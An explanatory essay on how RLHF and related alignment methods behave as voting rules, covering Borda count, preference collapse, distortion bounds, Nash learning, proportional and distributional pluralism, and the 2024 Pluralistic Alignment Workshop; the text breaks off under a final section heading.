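*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. All five prefer red to green and two prefer red to blue, so red gets 7 points, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red therefore earns the highest reward, although a majority puts blue first.

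Solving the equations for this example gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model matches each colour's average win rate. Red, for example, wins 70% of its comparisons in both columns. But the model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

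Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive and think a model should answer blue. But two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, which is a reason to prefer red. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and its critics say this rewards blandness. Which colour is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, and the rankings don't record that.

Green's influence is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green, which is nobody's favourite, makes red the winner, although no one has changed their mind about red and blue.

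Some developers have several people label each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This can change which answer a model learns to give, even though it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. Blue wins two and red wins one, so blue would now get the highest reward.

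### Preference collapse

The model's behaviour also depends on its starting probabilities and on β, which sets how strongly training penalises moving away from them. If the starting model gives the three colours equal probability, then at β = 1 the trained model answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At β = 0.1 it answers red about 95% of the time and almost never answers green.

This narrowing is an example of preference collapse. The rewards for red and blue differ by only 0.3, and three of the five people prefer blue, but the model almost always answers red. One remedy researchers have tried is a larger β, which limits the collapse.

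But a larger β also gives the starting model more influence. Suppose this model answers blue 60% of the time, red 30% and green 10%. At β = 1, training raises red to 39%, but blue remains the most common answer at 58%. The Borda theorem thus predicts which responses training will increase most, not which will be most common afterwards. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the outcome is then a compromise between people's preferences and the tendencies of a model that was trained to predict text and has no claim to represent anyone.

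### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score also depends on how often each competitor appears. In the colour example, red earns the highest reward only if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses in the comparisons. Green's share depends on the model that wrote the responses, not on the five people, and language models often write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

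Suppose the model supplies three more shades of blue that people can't tell apart, so they choose between any two blues at random. Red now gets 13 points, 5 against green and 2 against each of the four blues. Each blue gets 3 against red, 3 against green and an average of 7.5 against the other three blues, or 13.5 in total, so blue wins. If the model then adds a second shade of green, red wins again, 18 to 16.5.

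Developers can delete exact copies, but near-copies are harder to detect. In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a remedy, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Their method represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared. The four blues then share roughly the weight a single blue would have had.

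Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that with these weights, and a small penalty on large rewards, a near-copy of an answer receives almost the same reward as the original, and adding it hardly changes the other rewards. The proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers, which depends on a good measure of similarity. "Close the street to cars" and "Don't close the street to cars" share most of their words, and a measure that treated them as similar would merge opposite opinions. Standard reward training doesn't use these weights, so it remains sensitive to how often a model repeats itself.

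### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If everybody prefers y to z, the Borda count ranks y above z, and so does the reward model in the theorem. But an actual reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for each response, so changing one score also changes others. In 2024, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proved that this can lead a reward model to rank z above y even when everyone prefers y. The proof covers linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and add up the results.

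*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains how this happens. In its example, each response has two features. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators want as much as possible of both, while the rest want as little as possible of the first and don't care about the second. They compare three responses:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to larger group | Value to smaller group |
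|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. The annotators therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting reward model scores a above b by the same amount as b above c. But a differs from b by one unit of the first feature, while b differs from c by one unit of each feature. The two gaps can be equal only if the second feature has no weight, so the reward model scores responses by the first feature alone.

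A response d with −0.1 of the first feature and 0.2 of the second is worth 0.1 to both groups, so everyone prefers it to c. But the reward model scores d below c because d has less of the first feature.

Asking annotators to compare c and d may not correct this. The full counterexample adds a near-copy of each of the three responses and includes every comparison between them. When d is close enough to c, ranking the two in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the training loss. Correcting the order would require more weight on the second feature, which would worsen the fit on the disputed comparisons, where the differences are larger. When annotators disagree, large weights also increase the loss, because they produce confident predictions that will often be wrong. This in effect limits the total weight the reward model can use, and most of it goes to fitting comparisons that are frequent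 or involve large differences.

The November 2026 version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that the failure also occurs with two kinds of nonlinear reward model, polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks that have bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. However, the counterexamples have to grow with the model. The proof uses 8 carefully placed responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. All these models work from fixed features, whereas developers often train the features too. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that transformers of fixed size have the same problem.

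These proofs show that the failure can happen, not that it is common. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. According to the paper, the problem is more relevant to methods such as constitutional AI, where the "voters" are a few written principles. There, a response that is both more helpful and less toxic than another could receive a lower reward.

The remedy it examines is to change the data. If at least two voters have different values, the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally, and the two responses always differ by the same amount, then a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. Developers can rescale the differences to make them equal in size, but equal coverage is much harder. It may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, because ordinary data collection doesn't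 ensure that a model's responses differ equally in every direction.

Even with such data, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority. According to the paper, this may not be a fault. If 51% of voters hold one set of values and 49% hold another, strict majority rule requires the model to follow the first set entirely, and to switch completely if 2% of voters change sides. A developer may prefer a reward that lies between the two.

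### What comparisons do not reveal

A developer might tolerate these failures if the model still served people well on average, but comparisons don't determine what is best on average either. Suppose 10% of people value a particular response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 90% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.048. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Someone for whom the difference is 0.048 picks the better one only 55.4% of the time. The particular response then wins

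0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.446 = 50%

of its comparisons. All other comparisons are also even, so no number of them can reveal which response is special. Yet its average value is 0.10, while that of the others is 0.043. The people in the minority care about twenty times as much, but they can't choose their favourite twenty times as often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use populations of this kind to show how much average utility any method can lose.

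Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more favourable result under stronger assumptions. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that everyone's vector of weights has the same length. The developer must also be able to pose a comparison in any direction of the feature space. Under these conditions, asking enough people for one comparison each is sufficient to find a response with close to the highest average utility. Requiring equal lengths in effect means assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall, which excludes populations like the one above.

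One comparison per person is still not enough for a developer who cares about inequality. If half of a city's residents have one set of weights and half have exactly the opposite, half will choose each response, whichever two the developer asks about. The results would be the same if the city were divided over a different issue, or if residents' weights pointed evenly in every direction. The developer would know that opinion is evenly balanced but not which responses would delight half the city and upset the other half.

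A second comparison from each person supplies the missing information. If the city is divided over cars, residents who choose the pro-car response once will tend to choose it again. Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. A developer can then calculate any welfare measure that depends on this distribution, including ones that penalise inequality. A single comparison is also enough if it records whether the person's preference is strong.

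Real annotators usually supply far more than two comparisons, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. But Ge and colleagues note that developers typically store the comparisons without recording who made them, so they lose track of which comparisons came from the same person. Adding an anonymous identifier for each annotator would preserve this information with little extra work, though a few dozen contractors would still be too few to represent a population.

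### Distortion and Nash learning

Dai and Fleisig had suggested judging RLHF by its distortion, the worst-case loss from using rankings instead of utilities. For a trained policy, this is the largest value, over all populations, of

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses y over z with probability

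σ(η × (u(y) − u(z)))

The parameter η (β in their notation) determines how reliably people choose the response they value more. At η = 0, people choose at random. At η = 4.6, they choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases. When η is small, the chance of choosing the better response exceeds 50% by an amount nearly proportional to how much better it is, so the choice frequencies show how much people care. When η is very large, people almost always choose the better response even if the difference is tiny, so the frequencies no longer show this.

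If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. At η = 4.6 this is 2.34, the ratio between the two average values in the example above.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves this bound. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, but does not convert the predictions into a single reward for each response. Instead, it looks for a policy that no other policy beats. Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method chooses the π that maximises

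the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In practice, the model approaches this policy by competing against versions of itself.

With a single prompt and no penalty for drifting, the result is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so the five people in the colour example would get blue. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the responses in the cycle. In the 23-voter example, where three voting rules picked three different winners, the maximal lottery gives B a probability of 64%, A 27% and C 9%.

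Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries as the target of alignment training. They cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect maximal lotteries, although adding near-copies can.

The distortion bound follows from the fact that no policy beats the Nash policy. It must win at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. The Bradley–Terry curve lies between two straight lines, which limit how far behind in average utility a policy can be if it wins half the time. For RLHF without a penalty, the proof has to use this step twice, so its upper bound is the square of the Nash bound:

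| η | Choice of a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF without a penalty, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The worst case for RLHF lies between the two columns. Gölz and colleagues proved that it is always above the Nash figure when there are at least three responses, and that for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the Nash figure.

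With the penalty that developers use, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with η. Suppose most people value response c at 1, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the reward model fits how a and b do against c and learns little from the rare comparisons between a and b. Both almost always lose to c, but the minority's firm choices can give b a slightly better record. If the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty prevents training from making c common, so the policy can only shift between a and b. It shifts towards b, although a is far better on average. Nash learning keeps its bound in this situation, for any starting model and any size of penalty.

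This failure requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model writes. Developers often collect comparisons of their own model's outputs, which reduces the mismatch. Those who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs are at greater risk. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when there is no mismatch. Haghtalab later returned to the problem with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning rewards with a limit on how extreme they can be. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore better read as a warning about reused data than as a description of RLHF in general.

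The guarantee for Nash learning also depends on idealised assumptions. It treats each prompt separately and assumes that training can produce any policy the penalty allows. A neural network, however, has to predict preferences on new prompts from what it learned on others, and this step allowed a reward model to reverse a unanimous preference. The guarantee also assumes that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same η. If some people answer carefully and others carelessly, the careful ones influence the results more.

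Nash learning doesn't make a model more pluralistic either. In the street example, B can be the Condorcet winner. Without a penalty, Nash learning would then train the model to answer B every time, a collapse as complete as any RLHF could produce. Researchers who want to preserve minority views have turned to proportional rules and ensembles of reward models.

### Groups that an average can hide

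Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Their method, GLHF, lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough comparisons, it achieves the Nash bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

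They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They then compared each group's average rating with what the best single policy for that group would have achieved. The six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. These are the average distortions for whichever group did worst:

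| Policy | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, with no training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee chosen at random.

In this test, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite η, for which the theory gives no guarantee. GLHF kept its advantage at η = 4, with 1.09 against 1.27 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and they chose the groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. A chatbot also has far more than four possible responses to most questions. The method can protect only groups that the developer has listed in advance and can recognise when a user asks a question.

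## The three forms restated as voting rules

Each form of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues define has a rough counterpart among voting rules. An Overton response resembles the result of a multiwinner rule. A distributional model follows random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and uses their favourite answer. A steerable model leaves the choice to whoever asks.

### The street example with full rankings

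First choices alone don't show how these rules differ, so suppose that 100 residents rank all three options for car-free streets:

| Residents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | A (expand broadly), B (expand with exemptions), C (no change) |
| 35 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, B, A |

B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, so B is the Condorcet winner. A has the most first-choice votes but loses to both B and C, because everyone else ranks it last.

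| Rule | Result | Counterpart in AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B, with 135 points to A's 90 and C's 75 | RLHF without a drift penalty, under idealised conditions |
| Maximal lottery | B every time | Nash learning without a drift penalty |
| Random dictatorship | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | Distributional pluralism |
| Multiwinner rule with three seats | A, B and C | Overton pluralism |
| No collective rule | Whatever each user requests | Steerable pluralism |

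B is a good compromise because nobody ranks it last, but a model that always answered B would never give 65 of the 100 residents their favourite answer. Random dictatorship instead uses only each resident's first choice, so its most frequent answer is A, which a majority of residents like least.

The Overton result involves no real voting, because a rule that fills three seats from three options has to choose them all. With two seats, the choice of rule matters. Taking the two options that do best in head-to-head votes gives B and C, which leaves out the favourite of 45 residents. Theorists who study committees and parliaments have developed axioms that rule out such outcomes.

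### What proportionality would add to Overton coverage

If n people share a list of k statements, a natural principle is that any n/k people who agree can claim one statement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turn this into an axiom called balanced justified representation. It requires a way to match each person to one statement so that all the statements represent equally many people, apart from rounding. The matching fails if at least n/k people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below it.

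Their method uses a language model to draft statements and to predict how each person would rate them. For 100 people and five statements, it looks for the statement that some group of 20 would rate highest, judging each group by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that the method satisfies the axiom if the language model's drafts and predictions are perfect.

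The researchers tested it on abortion policy. The system produced five statements from the written opinions of 100 US residents. The researchers then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements and asked them to rate it. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result on a divisive subject, though it covers only one question.

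The axiom would give Overton coverage a reason for its threshold of support. With five statements, a group needs 20% of the population to be guaranteed a place, and a view with 5% support would need a list of 20. Among the roughly 60 people who answered each OvertonBench question, a five-statement list would guarantee a place only to groups of 12 or more, not to viewpoints with a single supporter. The developer still chooses the response's length, but that length then determines the threshold.

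The other addition is a limit on false balance. Recall and precision can't detect the imbalance in a response that gives one paragraph each to A and B and three to C. But if each paragraph counts as a statement that represents 20 people, 25 of A's 45 supporters are assigned to paragraphs about other views. A group of 20 is large enough to be entitled to its own paragraph, so the response fails the axiom. A response with two paragraphs for A, two for B and one for C would pass.

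Statements also differ in length. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives each statement a cost and the whole list a budget. If the cost is the number of words and 100 people share 300 words, a 60-word statement needs the support of 20 people and a 30-word statement needs only 10. A group too small to claim a paragraph could therefore still claim a sentence.

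Proportionality can't replace the Overton definition, because it doesn't guarantee a place to a well-supported view that few people hold. Proportionality axioms also mostly set minimums for how much representation a group gets. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) points out that researchers have largely equated proportional representation with avoiding underrepresentation, and that established proportional rules can give a group more than its share.

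### First choices that comparisons do not reveal

A distributional model needs to know how many people favour each answer. RLHF data usually consist of pooled comparisons, and these may not contain that information. Consider two populations:

- Half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

In both populations, every pair of options splits people 50 to 50. But half of the first population ranks A first and nobody ranks B first, while half of the second ranks B first and nobody ranks A first. A method that learns only from the pooled comparisons has to treat the two populations alike, so it can't answer in the right proportions for both. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair to prove that no such method can implement random dictatorship.

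The street example has the same problem. In another hypothetical city, 25 residents rank the options A > B > C, 20 rank them A > C > B, and 55 rank them B > C > A. Again, B beats A by 55 to 45, C beats A by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 80 to 20. But now a majority ranks B first, and nobody ranks C first. A developer could not tell which city supplied the data by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

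This obstacle is much easier to remove than Arrow's, because it comes from the form of the data. Asking people for their favourite answer measures first choices directly, which is why researchers can train and test distributional models on opinion polls. Comparisons also suffice if the developer records who made them and each person compares every pair. For larger sets of responses, Halpern and colleagues report in their survey of alignment and social choice that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three reveals almost everything about the distribution of preferences.

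### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues ask how close a method can get to proportional answers when it has only pooled comparisons. They want a rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving an option up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers y to z, the rule gives y at least as much probability as z.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each option's probability, divided by the share of people who rank it first, is at least some positive number α, which may depend on the profile.
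- **Population-bounded manipulability:** if a group that shares a favourite misreports its other preferences, the favourite's probability cannot exceed a limit that depends on the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability | Learnable from pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
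| Borda count | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim, Zhang and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their rule starts from an upper limit, u, on each option's share of first choices. Anyone who ranks A first also prefers A to every other option, so A's share can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. In the street example, u is 45% for A, 55% for B and 20% for C. The shares must add up to 100%, so these upper limits also imply lower limits of 25% for A and 35% for B.

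The rule then gives each option a probability proportional to its upper limit. The three limits add up to 1.2, so the probabilities are

A: 0.45/1.2 = 37.5%

B: 0.55/1.2 = 45.8%

C: 0.20/1.2 = 16.7%

The true shares of first choices are 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C. The rule gives A and C each 83% of the probability they should have, and gives B 131%. It gives the same probabilities in the other city, where B has 55% of first choices and C has none. Whichever of these cities produced the data, every option gets at least 83% of the probability it should have. A developer can calculate this guaranteed minimum, 1/1.2, from the comparisons alone.

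The guarantee can become weak when there are many options. Suppose there are 20 options and every comparison is evenly split. The safest policy gives each option 5%, but half the population might favour one of them, and that option would then get only a tenth of its proportional share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with M options, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share for every population.

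The manipulation axiom is also less demanding than it may sound. In the worst case, a group making up 20% of the population could raise its favourite to 60%, but the limit for a particular profile is often much lower. In the street example, A's supporters could not get A above 45%, however they misreported.

**The conflict with majority rule.** No rule can satisfy both proportional alignment and the requirement to choose a Condorcet winner with certainty. If 55% of people prefer B to A and there are no other options, choosing the Condorcet winner means answering B every time, while proportional alignment requires some probability for A. The researchers therefore add a setting, here called s (β in their notation), that moves between the two aims. Each option's probability becomes proportional to u × exp(s × u). In the street example this gives:

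| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| s = 10 | 22.9% | 76.2% | 0.8% |
| s = 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons. The win rate in the next table is the chance that a random person prefers the recommended film to one chosen at random. The last column shows the lowest ratio, among the films, of a film's probability of being recommended to its share of first choices.

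| Method | Win rate | Worst-served film |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, s = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |

Proportionality therefore reduced majority approval considerably. At high values of s, the rule matched RLHF on both measures. Groups also gained less from misreporting under the proportional rule. On average, a group that misreported could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under the rule with s = 1.

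The results for language models are less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. The most under-represented colour got 9% of the share it was due, compared with none under direct preference optimization (DPO). They also trained the model on instructions where 80% of a simulated population wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. In theory, the formula reproduces the shares exactly when there are two options, so both kinds of answer should have received their full share, for a score of 1. The score was 0.14 when the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, and 0.50 when they differed in tone. DPO scored 0.13 and 0.38. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the noise to GPT-4.1, which classified the responses.

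### Reward models that disagree as people do

A developer can also keep several reward models instead of turning the comparisons into one policy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward model as a weighted voter. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the reward models that score y above z equals the share of people who prefer y to z. The error is the average squared difference between the two.

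In the streets example, three reward models are perfectly calibrated if they rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 respectively. The developer trains a separate policy on each model. The system can then provide all three forms of pluralism: it can present the policies' answers together, use the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Training does not require annotators' names or dividing people into groups.

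Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right first choices. The comparisons from the street example also fit the other city's three rankings, with weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. Reward models with those rankings and weights are perfectly calibrated too, but none of them ranks C first. A list of the policies' favourite answers would omit C, and a lottery among them would never select it, although C is the favourite of 20 residents. The method therefore preserves disagreement about pairs, but Overton and distributional pluralism both require more than that.

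A small set of reward models is enough for a good approximation, however large the population. If k people drawn at random could each supply a reward model, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with known preferences, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

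A calibrated set might include a reward model that most people would find repugnant. The researchers measure how often each reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that a developer can remove the most extreme ones without increasing calibration error beyond a certain limit, but that limit is loose. If the typical error is 2 percentage points, removing every model whose disagreement rate exceeds five times the lowest possible rate plus 12 points could raise the error to as much as 27 points. The test also measures only disagreement with the population, so it can't distinguish a dangerous outlook from an unusual one. Using it would bring back the question of which views are reasonable.

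In practice, they train the reward models one at a time:

1. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response, not just from the majority's choice.
2. The next one learns from the difference between those shares and the votes of the existing set.
3. The developer recalculates all the weights to reduce the remaining error, and repeats the process until adding models no longer helps.

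They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets in which several human or simulated annotators had judged each pair. Sets of two to four reward models often had lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

The comparison treats a single reward model's preference as an all-or-nothing vote. If 63% of people prefer y, such a vote is off by 37 points, while two reward models with weights of 0.63 and 0.37 can match the split exactly. A single Bradley–Terry reward model can also predict a 63% chance, so the figures don't show that several models predict disagreement better than one can. The advantage of a set is that each member can be used to train a policy with a consistent viewpoint, but the researchers did not train those policies. They had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50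 prompts. The rankings differed substantially, though less on Reddit summaries than in the other three cases.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

The same task looks different when the developer has complete rankings. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask which features of n rankings can survive in a smaller collection of k rankings, each of which might then become a reward model. Every n/k people should count for one ranking in the result. They study three axioms:

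- **Positional proportionality:** if enough people to fill t rankings place an option in their top two, at least t of the final rankings must also do so, and likewise for every other position.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if enough people to fill t rankings prefer y to z, at least t of the final rankings must put y above z.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if enough people to fill t rankings share the same top two options, in either order, at least t of the final rankings must have those two on top, and likewise for larger and smaller sets.

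In the streets example, suppose a developer wants five rankings, so each stands for 20 residents. Two copies of A > B > C, two of B > C > A and one of C > B > A satisfy all three axioms. The first-choice shares for A, B and C are 40%, 40% and 20%, close to the original 45%, 35% and 20%.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can always satisfy positional proportionality, and the same is true of proportionality for solid coalitions. Pairwise proportionality can be impossible to satisfy for any k of at least 2 when there are at least k + 2 people. This is surprising because pairwise proportionality requires only the pairwise shares rounded down. In their simplest counterexample, four rankings of 24 options must be reduced to two. An exhaustive search of the four-to-two case found no counterexample with up to seven options, so the problem may be rare in small cases.

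When everyone's preferences fit along a single line, some collection always satisfies all three axioms. Majority voting also avoids cycles under this condition. The street options fit this pattern, running from broad expansion through exemptions to no change. The guarantee doesn't extend to the many moral and political questions that involve more than one dimension.

These results show what is possible with full information. Annotators often compare only a few responses, and a reward model may be unable to learn every possible ranking of them. Halpern, Liu and colleagues leave both problems open.

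### Random dictatorship in a single model

To follow random dictatorship literally, a developer could train one model per person and pick one at random for each question. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues show that a single model can give each person the same average benefit as this procedure. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, and assume that each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of its known features.

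Under that assumption, one list of numbers, which the paper calls the model's impact, summarises how the model's choices shift each feature on average. A person's expected benefit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Two models with the same impact therefore give each person the same expected benefit. The paper proves that a single model can match the impact of the lottery over people's ideal models, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, with the model's own randomness replacing the lottery's draw.

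Random dictatorship has two attractive properties in this setting. If everyone has the same preferences, it chooses the option they all like best. It is also strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A person's report matters only when the lottery picks that person, and then an honest report gives them what they want.

Ordinary RLHF can have the same average effect. If the questions in use resemble those in training, a model trained on pooled labels has the same effect on average as a system that picks a random labeler for each question and follows that person's choice. That system is random dictatorship when labelers choose consistently and each supplies the same share of labels on every question.

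The result is compatible with the finding that RLHF follows the Borda count and collapses onto one answer, because the system uses the rewards differently. Here it chooses each option with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, as RLHF did with Ana's and Ben's labels at β = 1. Collapse occurs when training pushes further towards the highest reward. The result also fits with the limits on pooled comparisons, because when there are only two options, a comparison shows a person's first choice.

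Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Suppose 90 residents would each gain 1 from closing a street, while 10 would each lose 20. Keeping it open is better by 110 in total, but a randomly chosen resident would close it 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in the worst case.

Such extreme cases did not arise in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In these datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses would still have been better off with coin tosses than with random dictatorship, and the same was true of RLHF and the policy with the highest average utility. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit and maximising the average within that limit.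 In these data, the average fell as the minimum rose, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate.

### Where the collective choice reappears

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must produce a single ranking, so none of the three forms contradicts it. How much it helps to fall outside the theorem's scope depends on whether people still have to agree on something else.

An Overton response with room for every reasonable answer avoids the conflict, since including A doesn't require leaving out B. The developer must still decide which answers are reasonable, but this is easier than ranking them. If residents vote on each answer separately and the developer includes all those above a threshold, no cycle can arise, and opinions about A don't affect whether C qualifies. But the result depends on how the developer groups answers. With a threshold of 15%, C qualifies with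 20% support. If the developer splits it into "no change" and "no change until there is a study", with 10% each, both drop out. The result also depends on who votes. If there isn't room for every reasonable answer, choosing among them becomes a multiwinner election, which has its own conflicts.

Distributional pluralism avoids picking one answer by using a lottery, and this rule, random dictatorship, has clear axioms in its favour. The rule doesn't specify who takes part in the lottery. Adding 50 commuters who all favour C to the 100 residents would raise C from 20% to 47% and make it the most common answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that anonymous RLHF already involves a choice of this kind, since whoever hires the labelers determines the weights. They regard who should set the weights as a question of governance that their mathematics can't answer.

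Steerable pluralism avoids collective choice more than the other two forms do, provided that an answer affects only the person who asked for it. If a user says that access matters most to her, nobody else's ranking is relevant. But if a user asks the model to answer as a member of a group, the problem of collective choice returns on a smaller scale. Residents with limited mobility, for example, disagree about the streets too, so the model has to choose among their views, list them or draw one at random. The problem also returns when a user names no perspective, because the developer then has to decide how the model answers by default.

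## The pluralistic alignment workshops of 2024 and 2026

NeurIPS hosted the first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, five months after the two position papers appeared at ICML. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists nine organisers, including Mitchell Gordon, who had co-written "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment". Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gave a keynote on the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment, according to his laboratory's *NeurIPS Keynote* (2025). The computer scientists Michael Bernstein and Melanie Mitchell also gave keynotes.

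There were at least 44 papers. NeurIPS lists 42 with two or more authors, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Tianyi Qiu each contributed a single-author paper.

### What the 2024 papers were about

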